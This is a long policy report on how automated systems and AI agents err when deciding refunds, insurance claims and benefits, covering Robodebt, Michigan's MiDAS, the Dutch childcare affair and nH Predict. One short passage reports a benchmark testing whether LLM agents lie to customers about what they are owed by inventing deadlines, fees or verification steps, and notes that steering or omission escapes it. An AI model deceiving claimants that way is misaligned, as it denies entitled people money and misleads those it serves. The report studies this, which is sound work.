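# Wrongful grants and wrongful denials: which way AI agents should lean when they decide refunds, claims and benefits

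## The two errors an agent can make when it decides a claim

A shopper wants a refund for a parcel that never came, a patient wants an insurer to pay for a scan, and a laid-off worker applies for unemployment benefit. Each of these requests is a claim, and someone has to decide whether the rules support it. Clerks and claims adjusters used to do nearly all of this work, but software now does part of it. The newest kind of software, the AI agent, can read the file, reach a decision and carry it out without waiting for a person. In this report, the claimant is whoever asks for the money, and the deployer is the agency or company that runs the agent and sets its instructions.

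An agent makes a wrongful grant when it approves or pays a claim that the rules do not support. It makes a wrongful denial when it refuses, cuts or stops something the claimant is entitled to.

| | The agent grants | The agent denies |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is valid | Correct grant | Wrongful denial |
| The claim is invalid | Wrongful grant | Correct denial |

A claim is "valid" if the rules support it on the true facts, whether or not the claimant can prove those facts. Many decisions are partial, and an agent that pays half of what is due has wrongfully denied the other half.

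### Why "false positive" is a bad name for either error

Statistics calls the two errors false positives and false negatives, but these terms are confusing here because the meaning of "positive" varies. In fraud detection, a positive is a suspicion of fraud, so a false positive is an honest person under investigation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) follows that usage in a hypothetical welfare case, where false positives are the errors that hurt vulnerable applicants. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), a false positive is a risky policy that the insurer should have turned down, so the error harms the insurer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the main US food assistance programme, uses a third meaning. The AI flags a possible payment error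 for a human reviewer before anyone grants or denies benefits, and a mistaken flag takes up five minutes of staff time.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, by the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), defines a decision as positive when it benefits the person it concerns. On that definition, a defendant whom the reoffending-prediction tool COMPAS wrongly marks as dangerous is a false negative, while most writing on COMPAS would call the same error a false positive. But the article later gives the policing software PredPol a false positive rate above 99%, where a false positive is a wrongful flag. If two careful authors can't use their definition consistently in one article, a team writing instructions for an agent probably can't either. From here on, this report therefore replaces "positive" with "wrongful grant" and "wrongful denial", which are clumsier but unambiguous.

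### An error rate means little without its denominator

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 900 are valid and 100 are invalid. The agent denies 5% of the valid claims, which makes 45 wrongful denials, and grants 30% of the invalid ones, which makes 30 wrongful grants. It issues 115 denials (45 wrong, 70 right) and 885 grants (30 wrong, 855 right).

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants |
|---|---|---|
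| Number | 45 | 30 |
| As a share of the claims where this error is possible | 5% of 900 valid claims | 30% of 100 invalid claims |
| As a share of the decisions of that kind | 39% of 115 denials | 3.4% of 885 grants |

So the deployer can truthfully report that it denies only one valid claim in twenty, while a critic can truthfully report that 39% of its denials are wrong. The pattern is reversed for wrongful grants. The agent approves nearly a third of the invalid claims, yet almost every payment it makes is proper.

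The cause is the mix of claims. Valid claims outnumber invalid ones nine to one, so a small share of the valid claims can be nearly as many as a large share of the invalid ones. If 990 of the 1,000 claims were valid, about 88% of the same agent's denials would be wrong. If only 500 were valid, fewer than 7% of its denials would be wrong, but 24% of its grants would be. The 5% of valid claims denied matters most to someone about to file one, and the 39% of denials that are wrong matters most to a supervisor with time to recheck some of them.

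This confusion arose nationally in 2023, when US states resumed checking who still qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, after a three-year pandemic pause. States dropped many people for procedural reasons, typically an unreturned form, without finding them ineligible. *Understanding Medicaid Procedural Disenrollment Rates* (Tolbert, Rudowitz and Drake, 2023) explained that the published rates looked contradictory because they were shares of different totals. Procedural cases made up 73% of everyone dropped but 20% of all the renewals that states had begun. In the District of Columbia, they made up 90% of people dropped but 27% of completed renewals, because the District was renewing most people. Neither kind of rate measures wrongful denials, since some of those dropped knew they no longer qualified and did not reply. *An Examination of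 Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) reported that by the end of the process states had dropped over 25 million people, 31% of those they reviewed. Of these removals, 69% were procedural, so roughly 17 million people lost coverage without anyone establishing whether they were entitled to it.

Other well-known figures need the same care. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of food assistance denials in 2023 were improper, up from 34% in 2019. Like the 39% above, that is a share of denials. It includes denials with a procedural fault such as inadequate notice, so it doesn't mean that 45% of the refused households should have received the money. The paper also cites Michigan's automated fraud detection system, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong about 93% of them. That is a share of accusations,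 not the chance that an honest claimant would be accused. Wrongful grants are usually measured as a share of money paid. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid. This estimate excludes honest mistakes and doesn't give the number of claims.

### Admitting a claim, paying it and demanding the money back

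An agent that decides a claim can be making any of three decisions. The first is whether to admit the claim, that is, to accept that the claimant is entitled. The second is whether to pay, how much and when. The third, which may come months later, is whether the payer should demand the money back. The European Commission draws similar distinctions in its guidance on the EU's AI Act, listing systems that help authorities decide whether to grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit.

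Whether a claim is valid and when to pay it are separate decisions. In US unemployment insurance, an adjudicator first decides whether the worker earned enough and lost the job through no fault of their own, and the former employer can dispute the worker's account. As Ho and colleagues describe, the Department of Labor scores the quality of that determination separately from the speed of the first payment, so a state can decide correctly and still pay late. Payment can also come before the claim is decided. Under the US rules for Medicaid plans run by private insurers, published in the eCFR, a patient who appeals against a cut to an approved service can, under certain conditions, keep receiving it until the appeal is over. If the appeal fails, the insurer may recover the cost if state policy and its contract allow.

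A payer can also make two errors when deciding whether to demand money back. It can fail to recover an improper payment, or it can pursue someone who was entitled to the money. The second error has the same effect as a wrongful denial, except that the claimant may already have spent the money. An agent with authority to approve refunds therefore should not automatically get authority to reclaim them. Evidence that justifies withholding a payment may be much too weak to justify a debt.

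### Delay as a denial that nobody records

The two-by-two table covers only claims that the agent has decided. An agent can also leave an entitled claimant without money, without refusing the claim, by taking months to decide or by asking for the same payslip repeatedly until the claimant gives up. The claimant may then be worse off than after a formal refusal, which usually comes with written reasons and a right of appeal.

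Some laws address part of this. Under the Medicaid rules just mentioned, a decision on a service that misses its deadline "constitutes a denial", and the insurer must send notice the day the deadline passes. Another part of the eCFR requires states to offer a hearing to anyone whose Medicaid claim is "denied or not acted upon promptly". Rules for employers' benefit plans, also in the eCFR, forbid a plan to run its claims procedure in a way that "unduly inhibits or hampers" claims. Charging a fee to file a claim is the standard example.

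Even so, some refusals are not counted as denials. Under the rules, a Medicaid insurer that refuses payment solely because the paperwork is not a "clean claim" has not made an adverse determination. Guidance from the State of Oregon explains that these refusals are mostly administrative, for instance because of a duplicate claim or a missing identification number for the doctor. Most of them are probably harmless, but an agent that can reject a claim as incomplete can avoid paying it without recording a denial.

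Slow decisions are common enough to matter. Ho and colleagues report that before the pandemic, about 90% of first unemployment payments went out within three weeks. The share then fell to nearly 50%, and around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days. Alaska met the 30-day limit for food assistance 39% of the time in 2023. A count of denials would miss all of these people. Tolbert and colleagues describe a worse variant, in which an enrollee sends in the documents but the case closes automatically before any worker has processed them. The state then records the closure as procedural, as it does for people who never replied.

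Some entitled people never file, and they are even harder to count. Only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance in 2022. Most of the others thought they were ineligible, and many of them may have been right. But if a chatbot wrongly tells an eligible person not to apply, that is also a wrongful denial, even though there is no claim on file.

Agents that hold conversations have other ways to do this, such as making up a requirement. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether agents lie to customers about what the customers are owed. It counts an invented deadline, fee or verification step as a false claim, even where the refusal itself is correct. It does not count steering or omission, so an agent that kept changing the subject or never mentioned the refund would pass.

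### Fixed rules, statistical scores and agents that converse

Three kinds of system decide claims, and they fail differently. The oldest applies fixed rules written by a person, such as an income limit. Such a program can grant claims as readily as it denies them. States automatically renewed 61% of the people who kept Medicaid after the 2023 reviews, using electronic records of income and similar data. When a fixed rule or the data behind it is wrong, the program makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position. Mistakes are easy to make when unemployment eligibility involves 3,600 separate requirements, by one count that Ho and colleagues cite.

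A statistical score is an estimate learned from past cases, such as the likelihood that a claim is fraudulent. Someone then sets the threshold at which the score triggers an action. Often the action is only to send the file to a person, but the European Commission classes fraud-flagging systems of this kind as high-risk because a flag can itself bring scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The two-by-two table fits scores best. Cofone and Strandburg note that error rates are easiest to compute for predictive systems, and that systems that generate text or act on their own need comparable measures, such as whether they are consistently biased in one direction.

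A language-model agent reads free text, asks the claimant questions, explains itself and then acts, for example by issuing a refund or closing the case. Its questions are part of the decision because they determine what evidence ends up in the file. US states have been moving toward such systems in stages. Ho and colleagues trace these stages from fraud detection to chatbots to tools that help adjudicate claims.

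These agents can also decide a claim badly and still reach the correct outcome. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which tests language models as insurance adjudicators, checks the individual rules as well as the final answer. On property claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged whether the contract excluded an expense in 44% of the cases where that rule mattered. The rate was about the same among cases where the model got some rule wrong but the final decision right. All of those cases would fall in the "correct" cells of the table, though the same mistake may lead to a wrong outcome on another claim.

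### Which way to lean

No agent will get every claim right, so the deployer has to choose which error to risk more of. If the agent can only grant or deny, the deployer makes this choice by setting one number, the grant threshold. The agent estimates from its evidence how likely the claim is to be valid (the entitlement probability) and grants the claim when the estimate is above the threshold. A lower threshold leads to more wrongful grants and fewer wrongful denials.

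Suppose the deployer in the 1,000-claim example raises the threshold, and the agent now grants 15% of invalid claims instead of 30% but denies 10% of valid ones instead of 5%. Wrongful grants fall by 15 and wrongful denials rise by 45. Counting only the harm from errors, the change is worth making if a wrongful grant does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful denial. For food assistance, Cofone and Strandburg think wrongful denials are worse, since refusing a family in need almost certainly does more harm than feeding one that could have managed. This is much less obvious for a shop refunding headphones. Errors also affect the deployer differently from everyone else, so a system's error profile, meaning how often it makes each error overall and for different groups, can hint at whose interests it serves.

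The rest of this report covers whether an agent should lean toward granting or denying claims, and how far. It starts with the record of benefit agencies, health insurers and payment systems, which shows how each lean has affected people. It then covers the costs of the two errors, the threshold that follows from those costs, and the options for a claim still in doubt. A language model may not follow the threshold it is given, so the next part covers how these agents lean in practice and what changes that. Auditing, appeals and recovery come after that, and retraining is last because it depends on the outcomes they reveal.

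## What happened when benefit agencies automated decisions

Benefit agencies automated decisions long before AI agents were available, and courts, auditors and public inquiries have examined several of the failures in detail. The systems in this section mostly applied fixed rules or statistical scores. Someone still had to decide how the systems should treat claimants whose records did not match or who never answered a letter, and that decision often did as much damage as the faulty data.

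### Robodebt and the invention of steady income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were social security overpayments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Staff had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, compliance officers took the 20,000 or so most suspicious mismatches each year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it, and it removed staff from most cases.

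Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but employers often gave only a total for the year. The department's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and assumed the person had earned the same amount in each one. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefit for the second half, would be treated as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were out of work.

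| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| True income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | Full rate |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 |

The claimant truthfully declared no income while out of work, but now appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. With the 10% penalty it added to many debts, the department demands A$6,435 from a claimant who owes nothing.

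The errors from averaging don't cancel out, even though the yearly total is right, because the claimant received no benefit in the months when the average was too low. Only the months when it was too high affect the result, and those errors all favour the department. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) thought this should have been obvious to senior officials, since many people on benefits work casually or for part of the year.

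Recipients could correct the figure, and corrections would have caught many of these mistakes. But the department had good reason to expect that most people would not reply, because only about 40% made contact in its 2015 pilots. It wrote to former recipients at old addresses and left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. It also asked about earnings from as long as five years before, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The public policy scholar Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, describes a web page where people who clicked "Next" to learn about their options accepted the debt by doing so.

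The department treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt, although silence is weak evidence about a claim. Someone who has moved house fails to reply whether or not the agency overpaid them, so a missing reply should leave the estimated probability that they were entitled to the money roughly unchanged.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,070 each, and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The claims were unlawful because averaging alone could not establish a debt. Some of the 433,000 may still have received the wrong amount, but nobody had made the inquiries needed to find out. The earlier judgment dealt separately with about 202,000 people whose debts the department had worked out from payslips,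 bank statements and other information they supplied. They received no compensation.

In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation, but the proposal that later went to cabinet did not mention averaging. In September 2016 the department moved from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Within three months, newspapers were full of stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. Ministers attacked the critics. Tribunal members rejected averaging in case after case, but the department kept using it. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month the class action began.

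Repairing the harm from Robodebt has taken longer than the scheme itself lasted. The government withdrew the debts and refunded what it had collected, and in 2021 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. That reopened the case, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Eligible people can take a fixed sum of A$1,750 or A$1,000, or ask for an individual assessment, and some bereaved relatives can claim where a debt contributed to a death. Individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action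 settlement*.

Robodebt also failed as a savings measure. The 2015 budget forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained it, but The New Daily puts the scheme's eventual cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so nearly three-quarters of it is probably money the government was never owed. The settlements, at up to A$660.5 million, are a better measure of the cost to the budget, though they leave out years of staff time.

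The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the business rules so that outside experts can check them. An expert could have found Robodebt's averaging error quickly with simple arithmetic.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had made much the same mistake two years earlier. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013, and from that October until August 2015 the program could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement was decided week by week. In one batch of findings that the agency later reversed, 72% had come from averaging a quarter's wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing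 insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Failing to reply counted against people here as well. The software followed logic trees, and one branch led from an unreturned questionnaire straight to a finding of fraud, according to the court record as summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that the program often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing data.

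Fraud requires intent as well as an overpayment, and an unreturned form is hardly evidence of intent. The consequences were also much harsher than in Australia. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes penalties of 400%, set by state law, so a person accused of fraudulently collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who lost her job, collected benefits she was eligible for, and later received a demand for more than $13,000.

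The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed its own fraud determinations. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

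The cases that an investigator had handled had a lower error rate, but the agency did not choose them at random, so the table can't show that human checking halves the error rate. A great many errors remained even after human checking.

In most of the reversals across both groups, the agency concluded that the claimant had received money without being entitled to it but had not meant to defraud anyone, so the 85% is not the share of people who should have kept their benefits. Many of the original payments were wrongful grants, and the agency's error was to punish the claimants for them. The better-known figure of 93%, which Ho and colleagues also use, comes from an earlier and smaller review, so 85% is the right figure for the fully automated findings as a whole. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count behind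 the 93% as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

Compensation took much longer. Four claimants sued contractors and agency staff in federal court, and in 2023 the appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Another group sued the agency in the state courts. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) allowed people to seek damages for breaches of constitutional rights, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024.

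More than 3,000 people share the settlement money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. MiDAS had wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people. Only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard could join the class action, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud* (2023). The agency had separately begun to refund $20.8 million in 2017.

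### A Dutch rule that made every mistake expensive

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a more sophisticated model and a far harsher rule. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and settled the final amount after the year ended. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past claims to score applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International later reported that staff saw that an application had been flagged but not why, which gave them little basis for disagreeing.

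A flag was dangerous because it could lead staff to take back a family's allowance for the entire year. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the authority reclaimed the full allowance if they could not show that they had paid all of their share, perhaps because of one missing receipt. For example, a family that had received €10,000 and was €300 short on its own contribution would owe the full €10,000, more than 30 times the amount in doubt. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

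While the court accepted the rule, a demand for €10,000 over a €300 shortfall counted as a correct decision. An auditor who checked decisions against the rules could have rated the authority highly while it was ruining families. An error profile is therefore only as useful as the rule that defines the errors, and an agent that applied this rule perfectly would have done more harm than one that applied it carelessly.

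In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Reporters, lawyers and a few members of parliament needed about three more years to establish how many others there were. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was discriminatory, and fined it. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of victims and offered each at least €30,000. Moynihan concludes from the Dutch and Australian cases that politicians underestimate how much automation failures can hurt them.

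### British families who never came home, on paper

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake with child benefit. Families normally lose this benefit if they leave the country for more than about eight weeks. HMRC looked for such families by checking its claimants against Home Office records of international travel. It suspended payments to around 23,500 families who seemed to have stayed abroad, and asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK.

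The travel records had gaps. People in Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin crossed the land border without a passport check, so the records showed their departure but not their return. Other people had booked a trip but never taken it.

Even small gaps in records matter when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose that 500,000 families travel abroad and 1% of them, or 5,000, emigrate. If the records missed the return journeys of 2% of the other 495,000, another 9,900 families would wrongly appear to have emigrated. About two-thirds of the families who appeared to have left would then be at home.

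HMRC could easily have caught many of these cases by checking payroll tax records, since a parent with a current job in the UK has probably not emigrated. It had done this in its pilot but dropped the check when it expanded the scheme. The Detail, a Belfast news site, and the *Guardian* reported the suspensions in autumn 2025. HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and promised to give families a month to reply before stopping their money. It later found that most of the suspended families were still entitled to the payments. HMRC corrected its mistake much faster than Australia did, probably because it had withheld payments rather than created debts, and because reporters caught the problem within weeks.

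### Paying first in the pandemic

In 2020, US unemployment insurance leaned the other way, towards paying claims. As millions of people lost their jobs that March, Congress created a programme for the self-employed and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, and added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit. Applicants to the new programme could at first certify their own eligibility without proof of earnings, because people needed money before the rent was due and states had no wage records for the self-employed to check. Even so, Ho and colleagues report delays that left many honest claimants waiting months.

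Leaning toward paying claims was expensive. The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud cost up to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. Even at that figure, about 85% of the money did not go to fraud, though some of it was improper for other reasons. The fraud also harmed some people who had lost their jobs. When they applied, they found that a thief had already claimed in their name, and they had to prove who they were before they could get anything. The wrongful grant to the thief led directly to a wrongful denial, or at least a long delay, for the real claimant.

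Much of the loss came from identity theft and had little to do with generosity toward doubtful claimants. A freelance musician with patchy records of last year's income may or may not qualify, and paying quickly is a defensible choice. Paying someone who is using a dead person's Social Security number benefits only the thief. States ran both risks because they had relaxed the proof of earnings while their identity checks were weak. They could have been lenient about earnings and strict about identity, although strict identity checks also shut out some honest people, especially those without documents or a decent phone.

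Michigan's unemployment agency made both wrongful denials and wrongful grants within a few years, partly with the same software. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, according to Bridge Michigan. Laws from 2011 that restricted eligibility presumably explain some of the fall, but Steve Gray, a former advocate for claimants who ran the agency from 2019, said it was "baked into the system". During the pandemic, the agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, according to an InsuranceNewsNet headline.

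After that, the agency became more suspicious of claimants again. Michigan Capitol Confidential, describing a state audit, reports 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had paid nothing on nearly 80% of those. Some of the unpaid claims must have been fraudulent, but others may have come from honest people still waiting for their money, and the count does not separate the two. The agency also demanded repayment from workers before it had dealt with their protests and appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2024) announced preliminary court approval for a $55 million settlement of that dispute.

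### California freezes a million claims

California's correction was the most abrupt. In late 2020, prosecutors revealed that people had been claiming unemployment benefits in the names of prison inmates. The state's Employment Development Department had a contractor screen existing claims, and around the new year it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims the contractor had marked as suspicious. In 2022, the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, reported that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

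Bank of America, which issued the debit cards that carried the benefits, also froze accounts using an automated fraud filter. A claimant whom the state had approved could still be unable to buy food because the bank was holding the money. Federal regulators fined the bank $225 million in 2022.

The freeze did stop fraud. Up to 500,000 of the claims were fraudulent or belonged to people who gave up trying to prove they were legitimate. At that ratio, freezing every claim makes sense if blocking one bad payment is worth more than delaying 1.2 good ones. A two-day hold might well pass that test. It is much harder to defend withholding money for weeks, in winter, from people with no wages and almost no chance of getting through by phone. California had no quick way to clear the honest majority, so a freeze meant as a precaution amounted to a mass denial of benefits.

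### Do automated systems drift toward denial?

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) argues that welfare systems, which both support and control people, shift easily toward suspicion and rarely shift back. Dedyaev judges the balance between support and control mainly by who bears the consequences of a mistaken flag. The paper argues that ordinary budget politics pushes toward control because officials can count money saved and violations found, but not crises averted. Dedyaev calls this pattern a ratchet because moving back takes a court ruling, a statute or a scandal.

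The evidence is a comparison of six state and county systems. Dedyaev scored each one on six features, such as the quality of its appeals and the point at which a human gets involved, at two or three moments in its history. The case for drift comes from three of them:

- In Michigan, MiDAS turned a system for paying benefits into one that accused people, and appeals became practically inaccessible.
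- New York's labor department kept and expanded the fraud detection it had introduced in the emergency of 2020, while its appeals got worse in practice.
- Illinois wrote the automatic assignment of Medicaid patients to insurance plans into law and extended managed care to about 80% of recipients. Patients who do not choose in time must stay in the plan that an algorithm picked.

New York also provides the best evidence on how agencies measure success. The department advertised more than $36 billion in prevented fraud but could not document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked for its basis. Moynihan notes that officials likewise measured Robodebt's success by gross savings rather than accuracy.

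By contrast, Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme, which began in 2021, uses records from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, and staff then offer those people help. If the prediction is wrong, the county has helped someone who might have managed anyway. There was pressure to make the programme stricter, because California had spent $24 billion on homelessness in five years while the number of homeless people rose. Yet none of the six features moved toward control in four years. Dedyaev credits the design: the programme cannot penalise anyone, staff make the decisions, no legal entitlement depends on the score, and outside researchers evaluate the results. Preliminary assessments found a substantial reduction in homelessness, but the key experimental results were still unpublished when Dedyaev wrote.

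An unemployment agency could not simply copy this. The Los Angeles programme picks people for extra help, whereas an agency that decides claims has to refuse some claimants. And the costs of error do not all fall on the county, as Dedyaev has it. A person whom the model overlooks gets no call and may lose their home, even though nobody has denied them anything. An agency can still borrow the narrower practice of keeping penalties and debts out of the automated part of the process.

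Michigan's unemployment agency switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings in August 2015, less than two years after they began. It was under pressure, since Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) was already reporting "a mounting chorus of critics" that month, but it did not wait for a supreme court ruling. These dates weaken Dedyaev's claim that reversal is slow and costly. Dedyaev writes that starting MiDAS took one administrative decision while stopping it took nine years, but nine years is roughly how long the victims waited for compensation. Dedyaev also says that MiDAS emerged from the pandemic, and pairs it with New York's system to argue that crises do not explain the drift. That comparison doesn't work because MiDAS dates from 2013.

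Cases outside the study give the argument mixed support. Robodebt and the Dutch affair fit it closely, since officials in both countries resisted years of complaints. HMRC also changed course only under outside pressure, but a few weeks of newspaper stories were enough. The pandemic programme fits less well because Congress pushed the whole country's unemployment system toward paying with a single law, which counts as outside force on Dedyaev's definition but was hardly rare or exhausting. Washington State, one of the study's six cases, also fits less well because its legislature strengthened support for young people leaving foster care through ordinary statutes in 2018 and 2022.

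The six cases show that this kind of drift happens, and Los Angeles shows that it isn't inevitable, but they can't show how common it is. Dedyaev chose each case for its role in the theory, did all the coding alone, and acknowledges that systems that cause conflict leave more documents than systems that change quietly. Only MiDAS went from control to a partial repair, so the claim about the cost of reversal rests on one example.

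Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are a biased sample because they became famous after going badly wrong and their victims fought back. People don't sue over being paid too much, so wrongful grants tend to surface later, as a total in an audit. To learn whether automated systems usually err toward denial, a researcher would have to choose systems at launch, before their results were known, and count both wrongful grants and wrongful denials for years.

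## Automated review of health insurance claims

The evidence on US health insurers depends less on scandals because many insurers must report how many requests they refuse, how many patients appeal and how many appeals succeed. These figures give at least a rough idea of how often their refusals are wrong.

Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member. The insurer must cover what traditional Medicare covers and, within limits, keeps any money it does not spend.

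### Before, during and after treatment

An insurer can refuse to pay at three points. The earliest is prior authorization, a request for provisional approval before the patient has the treatment or anyone sends a bill (US Federal Register, 2025). The doctor's office submits the diagnosis, the planned procedure and the medical records. Software can compare these with the insurer's criteria and approve the request at once, or pass it to a nurse or doctor.

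Once a patient is in a hospital or nursing home, the insurer usually approves a few days at a time and reviews the case as the stay goes on. An algorithm may forecast when the patient should be ready to leave.

After treatment, the provider sends a claim with codes for the diagnosis and each service, and software checks whether the codes fit the coverage rules. Denials at this stage are common. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers selling through the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, with rates ranging from 3% to 36%.

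A wrongful denial before treatment may leave the patient without care. If the denial comes during a stay, the patient has to leave early or start paying. If it comes after treatment, the patient has already had the care and the dispute is over the bill. A deployer therefore has more reason to be careful with software that reviews requests for scans or nursing-home days than with software that reviews bills.

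State insurance regulators surveyed 93 companies and found that 84% of health insurers use AI or machine learning in some way, but only 12% use it to deny prior authorizations (Recamara, 2026, *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*). The 12% figure may be low, since an insurer might not count software that recommends a denial for a doctor to sign.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

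NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, built nH Predict to forecast how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the complaint summarised in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million past patients.

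Such an estimate describes how long similar patients stayed, but doesn't establish how long this patient needs or what Medicare's rules cover. Suppose similar patients stayed 20 days on average, some for 10 and some for 35. A forecast of 20 days is useful for planning the move home, but ending coverage at day 20 would be too early for everyone who needed longer, even if the average were exactly right. Some of the past patients may also have left because their insurer stopped paying, in which case the forecast partly reflects past denials.

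NaviHealth set staff a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and those who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, attributes this to naviHealth's internal documents. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgement. If they applied it to an average across many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

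UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It told Payerchin that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company decides coverage by Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That could be literally true even if the critics are right about the tool's effect, because a doctor could sign every denial while the staff preparing the cases were under pressure to match the tool's forecast.

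### What the Lokken case has and hasn't established

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, stopped paying for his nursing-home rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family appealed several times and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later. His estate leads a proposed class action that began in November 2023. Another plaintiff is the estate of Dale Tetzloff, a stroke patient. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his care after 20 days, resumed when his wife won an appeal, and stopped again after 40.

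The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the 90% figure describes a tiny and probably unrepresentative group. By the same measure, Lokken's denial would count as correct, because his appeals failed.

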